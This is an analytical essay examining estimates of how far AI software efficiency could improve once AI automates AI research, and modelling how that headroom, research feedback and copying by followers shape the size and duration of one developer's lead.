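Even the bottom of the range, a gain of 6 orders of magnitude in effective compute, would be a big change. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about its effect. A company that started with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert, might end up with 30 million that think four times as fast as before. The gap in ability between each of them and a top human expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

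### From ASARA to human learning

By Davidson and Houlden's estimates, a person becomes an expert with far less computation than it takes to train ASARA. They assume that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and that a person learns for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. They also assume that training ASARA takes 10²⁸ FLOP and that, once trained, it gets as much research out of each operation as a human expert does. On these assumptions, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as ASARA's training, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude.

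Both figures could easily be wrong, so the estimate is a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. An ASARA that takes more compute to train has more room to improve, because it starts further from the brain's efficiency. If a developer trained ASARA with only 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap would be 2 orders of magnitude.

The comparison leaves out the millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain. This is fair if evolution did for the brain what researchers do when they design ASARA, since their work doesn't count towards its training either, but less fair if people are born knowing a lot that an AI has to learn.

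### Beyond human learning

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways a learner could be more efficient than a human. The last column shows how much support each has.

| Source of improvement | Factor | OOMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | Calculation that applies a rule for language models to brains |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Rough arithmetic from hours of study |
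| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Guess |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | Guess |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Rough arithmetic from IQ |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Guess |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Guess |
| **Sum of the seven** | | **4 to 14** | |
| Sum after a cut for double counting | | 4 to 10 | Judgement |
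| Gap from ASARA to human learning | 100 to 1,000,000 | 2 to 6 | Assumed training cost and estimated brain computation |
| **Total headroom** | | **6 to 16** | |

None of the seven is a measurement. The first, which is also the largest, comes closest. It relies on a 2022 DeepMind study, nicknamed Chinchilla, which found that a language model makes the best use of its training compute when it is trained on about 20 tokens (small pieces of text) per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, treated here as parameters. If it takes in one piece of data a second, it gets only 10⁹ in 30 years. The Chinchilla rule would call for about 2 × 10¹⁵, two million times as many and far more than a lifetime allows. A smaller brain with far more experience could learn as much with less computation. Tamay Besiroglu wrote code for Davidson and Houlden to calculate the reduction and found that it was 4.5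 OOMs.

That figure is hard to take literally. A saving of 4.5 OOMs from 10²⁴ leaves about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and OpenAI used roughly 10,000 times as much to train GPT-3 in 2020 without getting anything like a human expert. So we can't use the formula to work out how much computation a Transformer needs to match a person. At most, it suggests that a system that already learns as well as a brain would benefit from more data. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the rule may not hold for brains, and their range for this item starts at only 1 OOM.

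The figures for relevant data are based on how people spend their time. Someone training to be an AI researcher studies relevant material for at most eight hours a day, so a learner that studied it around the clock would gain a factor of three. Replacing the time people spend studying subjects like history and poetry could raise that to ten. The data could also be better. People learn faster when a good teacher has organised the material, and AI could produce even better lessons, including examples of work that no human could do.

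The brain also has biological constraints. Its signals travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts to nearby activity, whereas a training algorithm can update an entire network at once. The brain also can't use the same weights in many places, as a Transformer can. But computers have their own constraints, such as how fast they can fetch data from memory. And AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips can't adapt hardware and software to each other, as evolution could with the brain.

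Some people learn much better than others whose brains are similar, so combining the genetic variants that help might produce someone far more intelligent than anyone alive. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, which holds about 10⁹ bits, whereas AI researchers could write much more complicated learning rules. The last item, coordination, differs from the others because it makes a team more capable without making any of its members a more efficient learner. For example, AI systems could share their internal states directly instead of talking.

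### How far can the guesses be trusted?

Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end from 14 orders of magnitude to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and because they might have counted some gains twice. Better data and more relevant data, for example, clearly overlap.

Some experimental evidence suggests that improvements overlap in this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested several improvements to language models separately and then all together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the models would become 21.7 times as efficient, but the actual gain was 7.9 times, or about two-thirds of the prediction in OOMs. Cutting 14 to 10 is a similar reduction, but Davidson and Houlden leave the lower end at 4, which the same reduction would bring down to about 2.7. The experiments used very small models, so they are only weak evidence about overlap in a list like this one.

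Adding up the ends of the ranges also assumes that the seven factors turn out either all low or all high. If they were independent, and each was equally likely to fall anywhere within its range, the sum would usually be between about 7 and 11 OOMs. But they probably aren't independent, because anyone who underestimates what a superhuman researcher could invent will probably do so for most of the factors.

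Critics have asked where the estimate's individual numbers come from, such as why better learning rules should bring a 3- to 30-fold gain rather than a gain of 300 or three million times. The laws of physics hardly constrain the answer. Davidson has conceded that the learning-rules item is a catch-all for whatever the other items miss, and that it is especially poorly grounded. He got the figures by asking various people how far learning could improve on the brain's, then having others review the results. He agrees that the real uncertainty is wider than the model's range.

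Another complaint is that the paper looks more rigorous than it is. Davidson and Houlden put their guesses into a standard model of economic growth and run many simulations with randomly chosen values, which could make a casual reader think the results rest on solid data. Davidson replies that the model is only four lines of code, and that spelling out the assumptions lets other people change them.

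Both sides have a point. No simulation can improve a guess about the limits of software, but the detailed list let a reader check the addition and notice that the upper ends add up to 14 OOMs, not the 12 Davidson had written. He corrected the sum but kept the cut-off at 10, so the top of the final range depends more on what seems plausible than on the items in the list. It is probably best to treat 6 and 16 OOMs as two scenarios worth considering, not as the ends of a confidence interval.

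When Davidson raised the assumed limit from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude above human learning, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one stayed about the same in his model, but the chance of fitting in ten years rose noticeably. So the disputed upper end of the range matters mainly for the most extreme outcomes.

Davidson acknowledges that his treatment of data is another weakness. His definition of software includes data, and much of the recent progress came from training on text that was already on the internet. AI researchers can't repeat that gain. They might generate better training material, but some of it has to come from outside the data centre. In its work on data bottlenecks, Forethought expects that AI's ability to do AI research could rise very quickly while its ability at economic tasks far removed from AI research rises much more slowly. For example, an AI may have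 seen many finished financial spreadsheets but never how an expert builds one step by step. Eleven OOMs of progress in AI research might therefore come with much less progress elsewhere.

The 6 to 16 OOMs are the improvement that remains after a developer has built ASARA. In a version of the model that starts with the AI of 2025, Davidson and Houlden add 3 OOMs for the progress made before ASARA, which gives a range of 9 to 19. If weaker AI systems speed up research a lot before ASARA arrives, more of this improvement will happen early and less will remain for the software explosion.

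### Why earlier estimates were higher

A February 2025 note from Forethought put the headroom at about 13 OOMs, with a range of 9 to 17. Davidson co-wrote it, and it shares most of its reasoning with the later estimate, so the two are not fully independent. The note starts from a hypothetical GPT-6 that takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, which makes it 5 OOMs less efficient than a human. For gains beyond human learning, it adds another 4 to 12 OOMs, a range taken from a draft of the later estimate.

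Davidson and Houlden lowered the midpoint from 13 to 11 orders of magnitude (OOMs) through two changes, neither based on a new measurement. They assumed that the first system would take a tenth as much computation to train, which removed 1 OOM. They also capped the gains beyond human learning at 10 OOMs, which lowered the midpoint of that part from 8 to 7.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives the 13-OOM figure in its summary, but its main text adds 5 and 7 OOMs to get 12. The paper equates 13 OOMs with about four jumps in capability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That comparison depends on a separate guess that capability will keep rising with effective compute as it has in the past.

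### Could progress slow down much earlier?

Software progress can stop accelerating long before software stops improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a plausible scenario in which a software explosion slows down after about 3 orders of magnitude of improvement, even though about 10 more remain. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes Davidson's older guess that a software explosion would last about 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, if it happened at all.

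These figures are compatible with a much higher ceiling. Let r be the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that r starts at about 1.2 and falls by the same amount with each OOM until it reaches zero at the limit. With 11 OOMs of headroom, r drops below 1 after about 1.8 OOMs. The other 9 are still available, but each takes longer than the last. If r started at 3.6, the top of their range, progress would keep accelerating for about 8 OOMs.

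Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt the fast period would last even that long. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon have far more ideas than they could test.

How soon depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The higher the elasticity, the more easily ideas can make up for missing experiments. A common formula for combining the two is

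research input = (½Lᵖ + ½Cᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/e

Here L is research labour, C is compute for experiments and e is the elasticity. The formula gives labour and compute equal weight, and when e is 1 it becomes the square root of L × C.

Suppose ASARA multiplies research labour by 900 while compute stays the same. At an elasticity of 1, which Davidson and Houlden assume, the research input rises by a factor of 30, before any allowance for duplicated effort. At an elasticity of 0.7, it rises by a factor of only about 4.5, and even unlimited labour would raise it by a factor of at most about 5.

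Erdil and Barnett take the elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, and know of no good estimate for AI research itself. They calculate that with this elasticity, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Their other evidence is that, of the software fields they looked at, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about 3 to 4 times a year. They also point out that programming libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated much of research without causing an explosion.

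This is weak evidence, as Epoch AI says. Better AI software reduces the compute that many experiments need, while more research in a factory doesn't automatically make its machines cheaper to run. But the most informative AI experiments are often about as large as the training run for the best current model, and they will keep needing as much compute if developers use every efficiency gain to train a better model. The elasticity for AI research could be well above or below 0.7.

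Erdil and Barnett aren't estimating the ceiling, though. Software progress could stall one order of magnitude after ASARA, with ten orders of magnitude of improvements still to find, and then resume when the developer bought more chips. The level at which progress stalled would depend on each developer's stock of chips, so it wouldn't be the same for everyone.

### How fast has software improved so far?

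Davidson and Houlden note that nobody has seen gains as large as their own upper figures, which is a reason to doubt those figures. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains over any period.

However, the GPT-2 figure measures how much cheaper an old capability became, while the headroom estimate concerns how much better AI could get with the same compute. There may be less room to make old capabilities cheaper, because a training run that is already small can only shrink so far. Davidson has accepted that this weakens the historical argument against a high ceiling.

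Other technologies have improved more. One critic cites transistors, whose cost fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answers that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, so they had easy gains to make. But evolution can also leave a lot of room for improvement. Forethought calculates that the best possible conventional chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second on 20 watts does about 5 × 10¹³ per joule, nearly 6 orders of magnitude less. If evolution fell that far short on energy efficiency, it may also have fallen far short on learning, though the energy gap doesn't prove this.

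Recent estimates of software progress are higher than older ones. In 2024, Ho and other researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability through pretraining had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk organization, fits a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025 that, at release, had needed the least training compute for their level of capability. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell about 16- to 60-fold a year, including improvements made after pretraining.

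This figure probably overstates the gains from better algorithms alone. Developers may have tuned later models to do well on the tests, or trained cheap models on the output of expensive ones without counting what the expensive ones cost. Newer models also often use more computation to think before they answer, which their training cost doesn't include.

The table shows how long software would take to gain 6, 11 or 16 OOMs if it kept improving at each of the estimated rates. It includes the two more recent estimates by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI.

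| Estimate of past progress | Gain per year | OOMs per year | Years to gain 6, 11 and 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 0.32 | 19, 34 and 50 |
| Ho and others (2024), 2012–2023 | 3 times | 0.48 | 13, 23 and 34 |
| Epoch AI, cost of matching GPT-2 | 4.6 times | 0.67 | 9, 17 and 24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 0.78 | 8, 14 and 21 |
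| Ho (2026), best guess | 10 times | 1 | 6, 11 and 16 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 1.2 | 5, 9 and 13 |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 1.8 | 3, 6 and 9 |

At past rates of software progress, 11 OOMs could take anywhere from 6 to 34 years. Davidson and Houlden equate one OOM with a year of progress, but that includes progress from chips. At the past pace they assume for software alone, 11 OOMs would take about 22 years.

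If MIRI's figures are roughly right, software improved by 2.4 to 3.6 OOMs in two years, more than the 2 OOMs in three years that Davidson and Houlden treat as the record. A large headroom would then seem less surprising, but developers would also be using it up faster and might have less left by the time they build ASARA.

### How much of that progress would continue on fixed hardware?

During a software explosion, AI software would have to improve without the growing stock of chips that accompanied past progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives an idea of how much that growth added to the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. In its experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. At 2017 training budgets, it was about 77 times as efficient. The paper extrapolates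 a 352-fold advantage at 2023 budgets, even for an early version of the Transformer.

The researchers can account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of it came from the Transformer and from the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against its data, which also helps more in larger runs. The other changes they included together gave only a 2.6-fold gain.

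Gains that grow with the size of the training run can make progress look steady even when no new techniques are being introduced. The researchers consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, an improvement on the ordinary Transformer. These models seem to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers.

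A developer with a fixed stock of chips would keep the gains it already had, and a new idea could still give it a large gain at once. If a developer with a 2023 training budget had still been using LSTMs, switching to Transformers would have brought the whole 352-fold improvement without extra hardware. But old ideas would no longer grow more valuable automatically, so all further progress would have to come from new ones.

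Davidson and Houlden allow for this in their estimate of the research feedback, r. An OpenAI study that held the level of capability fixed found that efficiency in recognising images doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI's method gave nine months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16, which lowers it from about 3 to 1.7, and then reduce it to 1.2 because research gets harder. They make no such cut to the headroom, which seems reasonable because the best possible software for a given set of chips doesn't depend on how anyone found the earlier improvements.

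But a developer with a fixed stock of chips might be unable to find some of the possible improvements. An algorithm may look useless in a small experiment and turn out to be excellent in a large one, as the Transformer's growing advantage suggests. Finding such an algorithm would take large experiments, and the developer could run only a limited number of them.

The evidence from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has big gaps. The largest model in its scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the study leaves out progress after 2023, including reasoning models, which by one estimate it cites were worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Still, the study found that replacing the LSTM with the Transformer was worth about 2.5 OOMs at 2023 compute budgets, which suggests that gaining 11 OOMs would take more than four further discoveries of that size,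 or a very large number of small ones.

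## How does the remaining headroom change the size and length of a lead?

How much the lead grows with more headroom depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up further research. When the speedup is moderate, raising the headroom from 6 to 16 OOMs makes the largest gap only about five times as big, and the gap starts to close while most of the possible improvements are still undiscovered. When the speedup is strong, the leader can get ahead by nearly the whole headroom, though perhaps for no longer than its original head start.

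These results come from running Davidson and Houlden's growth model twice, once for a leader and once for a follower. The model, as Forethought published it, describes a single developer that has just built ASARA and has a fixed stock of chips.

### The growth model

Davidson and Houlden start from an equation that economists use for technological progress in general:

dS/dt = k × R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, dS/dt is how fast it is improving, R is the research input and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. At its median value of 0.6, doubling the research done at the same time makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta), with a median of 0.25, sets how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

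The research input combines research labour, L, with the computing power available for experiments, C:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

The median for α (alpha) is 0.5, which gives labour (L) and computing power (C) equal weight. C stays the same because the developer gets no more chips, while L grows in proportion to S because AI now does all the research.

Putting these pieces together gives a rule for how long each doubling of software takes compared with the one before:

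next doubling time = this doubling time × 2^(β − λα)

At the median values, the exponent is 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. If β were larger than λα, each doubling would take longer than the last.

Davidson and Houlden rewrite the rule with two quantities that are easier to estimate. One is p = λα, which is not the p of the earlier formulas. It measures how much faster software improves when a developer suddenly doubles the number of researchers working in parallel. At the median of 0.3, the pace rises by 2^0.3, or about 23%. The other is r = λα/β, the returns to software R&D. The rule then becomes:

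next doubling time = this doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Whether progress speeds up still depends on whether r is above 1, and p determines how sharply the pace changes.

If r stayed above 1, this rule would make software infinitely good in a finite time, so Davidson and Houlden have r fall steadily to zero at the limit. They warn that the steady fall is a very specific assumption and could make progress slow too early or too late.

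A "doubling of software" here means any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, or four times a year, and that this accounts for half of all AI progress. A full year of progress, which they equate with 1 OOM of effective compute, is therefore worth eight software doublings. (A note in the paper mentions four doublings a year, but those are doublings of effective compute, each worth about two of software.)

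| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from ASARA | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software R&D, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Headroom, in OOMs | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The median for r starts from Epoch AI's data on image recognition, where each doubling of the number of researchers came with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8, because a developer that trains AI more efficiently can also make it smarter, which helps research more than extra copies do. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining, then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing. Their cuts for fixed hardware and for research getting harder bring it to 1.2.

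The allowance for smarter AI is especially uncertain. Davidson's median values imply that an AI trained with ten times as much effective compute makes research go four times as fast. In a discussion of Forethought's paper, he recalculated this factor from a survey of AI researchers and a guess about how ability rises with compute, and got only 2.2. He accepted that he might have given too much weight to intelligence, but the lower figure would also make it better to run more copies of an AI than to train a smarter one, which seemed wrong to him.

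Toby Ord has the opposite worry about this family of economic models. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he points out that many of them measure how efficiently AI does research and leave out how intelligent it is. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and suggests treating it as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

### The chance of a thousandfold lead

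Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. They report how often the developer makes several years of ordinary progress in a short period. That frequency also gives the chance of a large gap between leader and follower. If the leader gains 3 OOMs in four months, a follower four months behind on the same path is 3 OOMs behind when those months end.

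| Progress by the leader | Within 12 months | Within 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 OOMs | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 OOMs | 18% | 12% |

By this reading, a four-month lag has about a 40% chance of becoming at least a thousandfold gap, and about a 10% chance of reaching at least 10 orders of magnitude. This assumes that the leader has already built ASARA, that neither developer gets more chips, and that the follower copies nothing. Davidson and Houlden say that readers should take at most one digit of each percentage seriously.

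The headroom mainly affects the largest gaps, because even the lowest headroom in the range allows 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). When Davidson used his higher limit on gains beyond human learning, the chance of gaining 10 OOMs within a year rose from about 15% to about 25%. The chance of gaining more than 15 OOMs within four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%.

The version of the model that starts before ASARA gave a higher chance of gaining 10 OOMs in a year than the main version did. In the main version, Davidson lowered r and the headroom to allow for improvements that weaker AI would already have found. The version that starts earlier doesn't need these reductions, and he thinks removing them affected the result more than modelling the gradual start did.

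### The leader slows down far below the ceiling

The leader's pace peaks when r falls to 1. Since r falls in a straight line from its starting value to zero, it reaches 1 when the leader has used this fraction of the headroom:

1 − 1/r

The r in this formula is the starting value. At the median of 1.2, the leader is fastest after using one sixth of the headroom, which is 1 OOM if the total is 6 OOMs, or 2.7 if it is 16. If r starts at 2, the leader speeds up until it has used half of the headroom, and if r starts at 3.6, until it has used 72%.

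If r starts below 1, which happens in about 42% of random draws from the range, ASARA still gives the leader a sudden boost. But the leader's pace is highest on the first day, because each improvement takes longer than the one before. At r = 0.4, the bottom of the range, a six-month lag produces a gap of only about 0.7 OOM, or a factor of five, and more headroom hardly changes it.

In this model, the follower can start closing the gap while the leader still has most of its improvements left to make. In the earlier example with a constant pace, the gap stayed the same until the leader ran out of improvements.

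### Six months apart

Suppose the leader builds ASARA at month 0 and an identical follower builds it at month 6, with neither copying the other. For simplicity, both start at the same level and make no progress before they have ASARA. Davidson and Houlden didn't model a race, so this example only illustrates what their equations imply. It uses their median values for everything except the headroom.

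| Headroom | Largest gap | When it is largest | When it has halved | Time the leader is at least 100 times ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 2.2 OOMs (about 160 times) | Month 6 | Month 12 | 3 months |
| 11 OOMs | 2.5 OOMs (about 340 times) | Month 8 | Month 16 | 7 months |
| 16 OOMs | 2.9 OOMs (about 750 times) | Month 9 | Month 18 | 10 months |

Adding 10 OOMs of headroom adds only about 0.7 OOM to the largest gap. The leader starts at about a third of an OOM a month in every case and doesn't accelerate much. Its pace peaks about 18% above the starting pace with the lowest headroom and 50% above it with the highest.

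Extra headroom increases the length of the lead more than its size, particularly if the leader needs a large advantage. The leader is at least a hundredfold ahead for three months with 6 OOMs of headroom and for ten months with 16.

The gap closes well before anyone reaches the ceiling. With 11 OOMs of headroom, the gap halves before the leader has used half of them. By month 19 the leader has used half, and its software is improving by about 1 OOM a year, the rate at which chips and software together improved AI before ASARA. Finding the remaining 5.5 OOMs takes many years.

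The initial speed-up affects the lead more than the headroom does. In the model, a developer that starts twice as fast goes through the whole process twice as fast. With 11 OOMs of headroom and a speed-up of 2, the largest gap is less than 0.7 OOM, and it doesn't halve until about month 50, a little over two years after its peak. With a speed-up of 32, the leader is about 5.8 OOMs ahead when the follower starts, but the gap halves within the next two months or so.

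These results depend heavily on the assumption that r starts falling immediately. If r stayed at 1.2 until the leader hit the ceiling, a leader with 11 OOMs of headroom would get there in about ten and a half months, when the follower had gained only 1.9 OOMs. The largest gap would be 9.1 OOMs instead of 2.5, and the follower would close it completely six months later. Headroom would then greatly affect the largest gap, which would range from 4.9 OOMs with the lowest headroom to 13.9 with the highest.

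Davidson and Houlden expect r to fall because research in most other fields has become harder more quickly than research on AI software, and software may come to resemble those fields. That is a reason to expect some fall, but not necessarily a linear one. So to predict the size of the gap, we would need to know both where the ceiling is and how research gets harder on the way there.

### When feedback is strong

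If r starts at 3.6, the top of the range, headroom becomes decisive. With 11 OOMs available, the leader takes about two and a half months to use the first 20% and about eight days to use the next 70%.

The follower hasn't started by then. It is nearly 11 OOMs behind at month 6, but it soon goes through the same burst and has closed most of the gap by month 9. The leader is therefore far ahead for about six months, the length of its original head start. A shorter lag would mainly shorten this period. Even a follower only one week behind would briefly trail by more than 7 OOMs.

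These speeds are hard to believe. At the peak, software doubles about every 20 minutes, which conflicts with Ord's argument that generation times probably can't shrink towards zero.

Davidson and Houlden allow for part of this problem. In another version of their model, a developer uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, so that training keeps up with the rest of the research. If software had to double five times before the pace of progress doubled in the original version, it has to double six times in this one. This changes the 57% chance of gaining 3 OOMs in a year by at most one percentage point. But this version has no minimum time for a training run either. With r at 3.6, software still doubles about once an hour at the peak.

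A firm minimum doubling time would make much more difference. The table compares strong feedback without a minimum to the same feedback when each doubling takes at least a week. A developer could produce a new model every month and stay within that limit, as long as each model brought no more than about four doublings. One week is only an example, since nobody knows what the minimum would be.

| Headroom | Largest gap, no minimum | When it has halved | Largest gap, one-week minimum | When it has halved |
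|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | Nearly 6 OOMs | Month 9 | 3.3 OOMs | Month 14 |
| 11 OOMs | Nearly 11 OOMs | Month 9 | 3.3 OOMs | Month 23 |
| 16 OOMs | Nearly 16 OOMs | Month 9 | 3.3 OOMs | Month 32 |

Without a minimum, the headroom sets the size of the gap and has almost no effect on how long it lasts. With a minimum, the headroom mainly affects how long the gap lasts. The leader can fit only 26 doublings into the six months that separate it from the follower, which limits the gap to about 3.3 OOMs, or 2,000 times, however much headroom remains. But each extra OOM of headroom lets the leader keep up this pace for another eight weeks, so a leader with a lot of headroom would stay that far ahead for well over a year.

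A one-week minimum doubling time wouldn't change the results for the median values, because the fastest doubling with those values takes between seven and a half and ten days. So the minimum rules out the most extreme leads without affecting the moderate ones. It also makes the strong-feedback case less reassuring for the follower, which would have to survive much longer before catching up.

### How strong is the feedback in 2026?

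On current evidence, AI's help with AI research is probably not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much AI would have to help. They multiply three quantities:

- how much software improves when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
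- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when the developer hires nobody and gets no more chips. Davidson and Houlden's r has the same threshold, but the product can describe today's AI, which still works alongside human researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for the link from research to software, because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They base the link from software to capability on the relationship between training compute and Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which a doubling of software efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. To sustain the acceleration, a gain of 4.5 points would have to double the research effort, an increase of roughly 15% a point.

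They then compare this with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. In a later survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which puts the product at a little under 0.6.

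Even this is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimate the gain, and because labour is only one input to research. In a METR survey they cite, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be a gain of only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

But the 15% threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, and research inputs have grown only threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%. The reported 9% would then be enough. But research inputs may also have grown more than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that its researchers find AI useful, but also that they are putting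 much more into each year's progress.

The feedback is probably getting stronger. The lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Code is an unreliable measure of research, because people can produce much more of it without learning much more. A more relevant measure is Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In all of these cases, companies were measuring their own products.

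In an August 2025 study by METR, forecasters were cautious about how soon the acceleration will come. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. At the recent rate of one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a six-month lag is a gap of half an OOM. If the rate tripled, the same lag would be a gap of 1.5 OOMs. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that AI's work on itself probably won't start an intelligence explosion, though he takes the possibility seriously.

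A product below 1 today is consistent with Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, which applies once AI does all the research. But until the feedback gets stronger, the headroom has little effect on the race. A leader whose research feedback loop is fading can't get near the ceiling quickly, wherever the ceiling is, and needs more people and chips to keep up its pace.

The leader's pace could also speed up and then slow down again while software still has plenty of room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run more cheaply, and less with work like designing new architectures. Suppose training depends on two processes that use the same amount of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process a hundred times as efficient, training would still need about half as much compute as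 before.

A fixed stock of chips could limit progress in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the amount of training compute. The leader's AI might then discover algorithms that would be useless until the leader bought more chips. A follower with the same number of chips would catch up at that level, and the headroom above it would not affect the race until one of them expanded its data centres.

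## How does copying change the speed of convergence?

In the races so far, the follower has mostly had to make every discovery itself, and it caught up because the leader slowed down. But a follower can also learn from the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff, stealing its code, or training a model on the output of the leader's model (*distillation*).

When the leader slows, the followers' gap in capability shrinks, but their lag in months does not. Copying can shrink both, even when the leader hasn't slowed.

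### A fixed share of the gap

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan adds copying to the follower's own research:

follower's progress per month = a + δ × gap

Here a is the follower's own research, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. A follower that is further behind has more to copy. Once it catches up, it has nothing left to copy and must rely on its own research.

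Without copying, a faster leader would keep pulling away until it slowed down. With copying, the gap moves towards a fixed size:

(ν − a) / δ

where ν is the leader's pace. At that size, copying exactly makes up for the follower's slower research. Suppose the leader gains 0.1 OOM a month, a little above the recent rate that Davidson and Houlden assume. The follower's own research adds 0.02 OOM a month, and copying closes 10% of the gap. The gap then settles at 0.8 OOM, which is a lag of eight months. If copying closed 20% of the gap a month, the lag would be four months.

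If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower catches up after this many months:

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The table applies this to a follower that was six months behind and keeping pace when the leader halted. One unit is a month of progress at the leader's old pace, so the follower starts six units behind. Each month, its own research adds about 0.2 units and copying closes about 13% of the gap.

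| Months after the leader halts | Gap | Progress per month from own research | Progress per month from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

At its starting speed, the follower would have caught up in six months. It takes twelve because it slows down as it runs out of things to copy. The first half of the gap closes in under four months and the second half takes more than eight.

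In Gan's full model, compute also doubles every six months and better AI makes research more productive. Copying closes 10.6% of the gap a month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The follower still needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. If its stock of chips didn't grow, as in a pure software explosion, the same equation would give about 15 months.

### Where the 81% comes from

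Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from copying. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for slowing AI development in the United States. It estimates that the American lead over China is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

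Gan then solved for the values of a and δ that fit a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up. The 81% is therefore another way of expressing the AI Futures Project's judgement, and can't count as evidence for it. The figure also depends heavily on the inputs. In the simpler version with constant research and the same twelve-month catch-up, copying would supply 94% of the follower's initial progress if the lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight.

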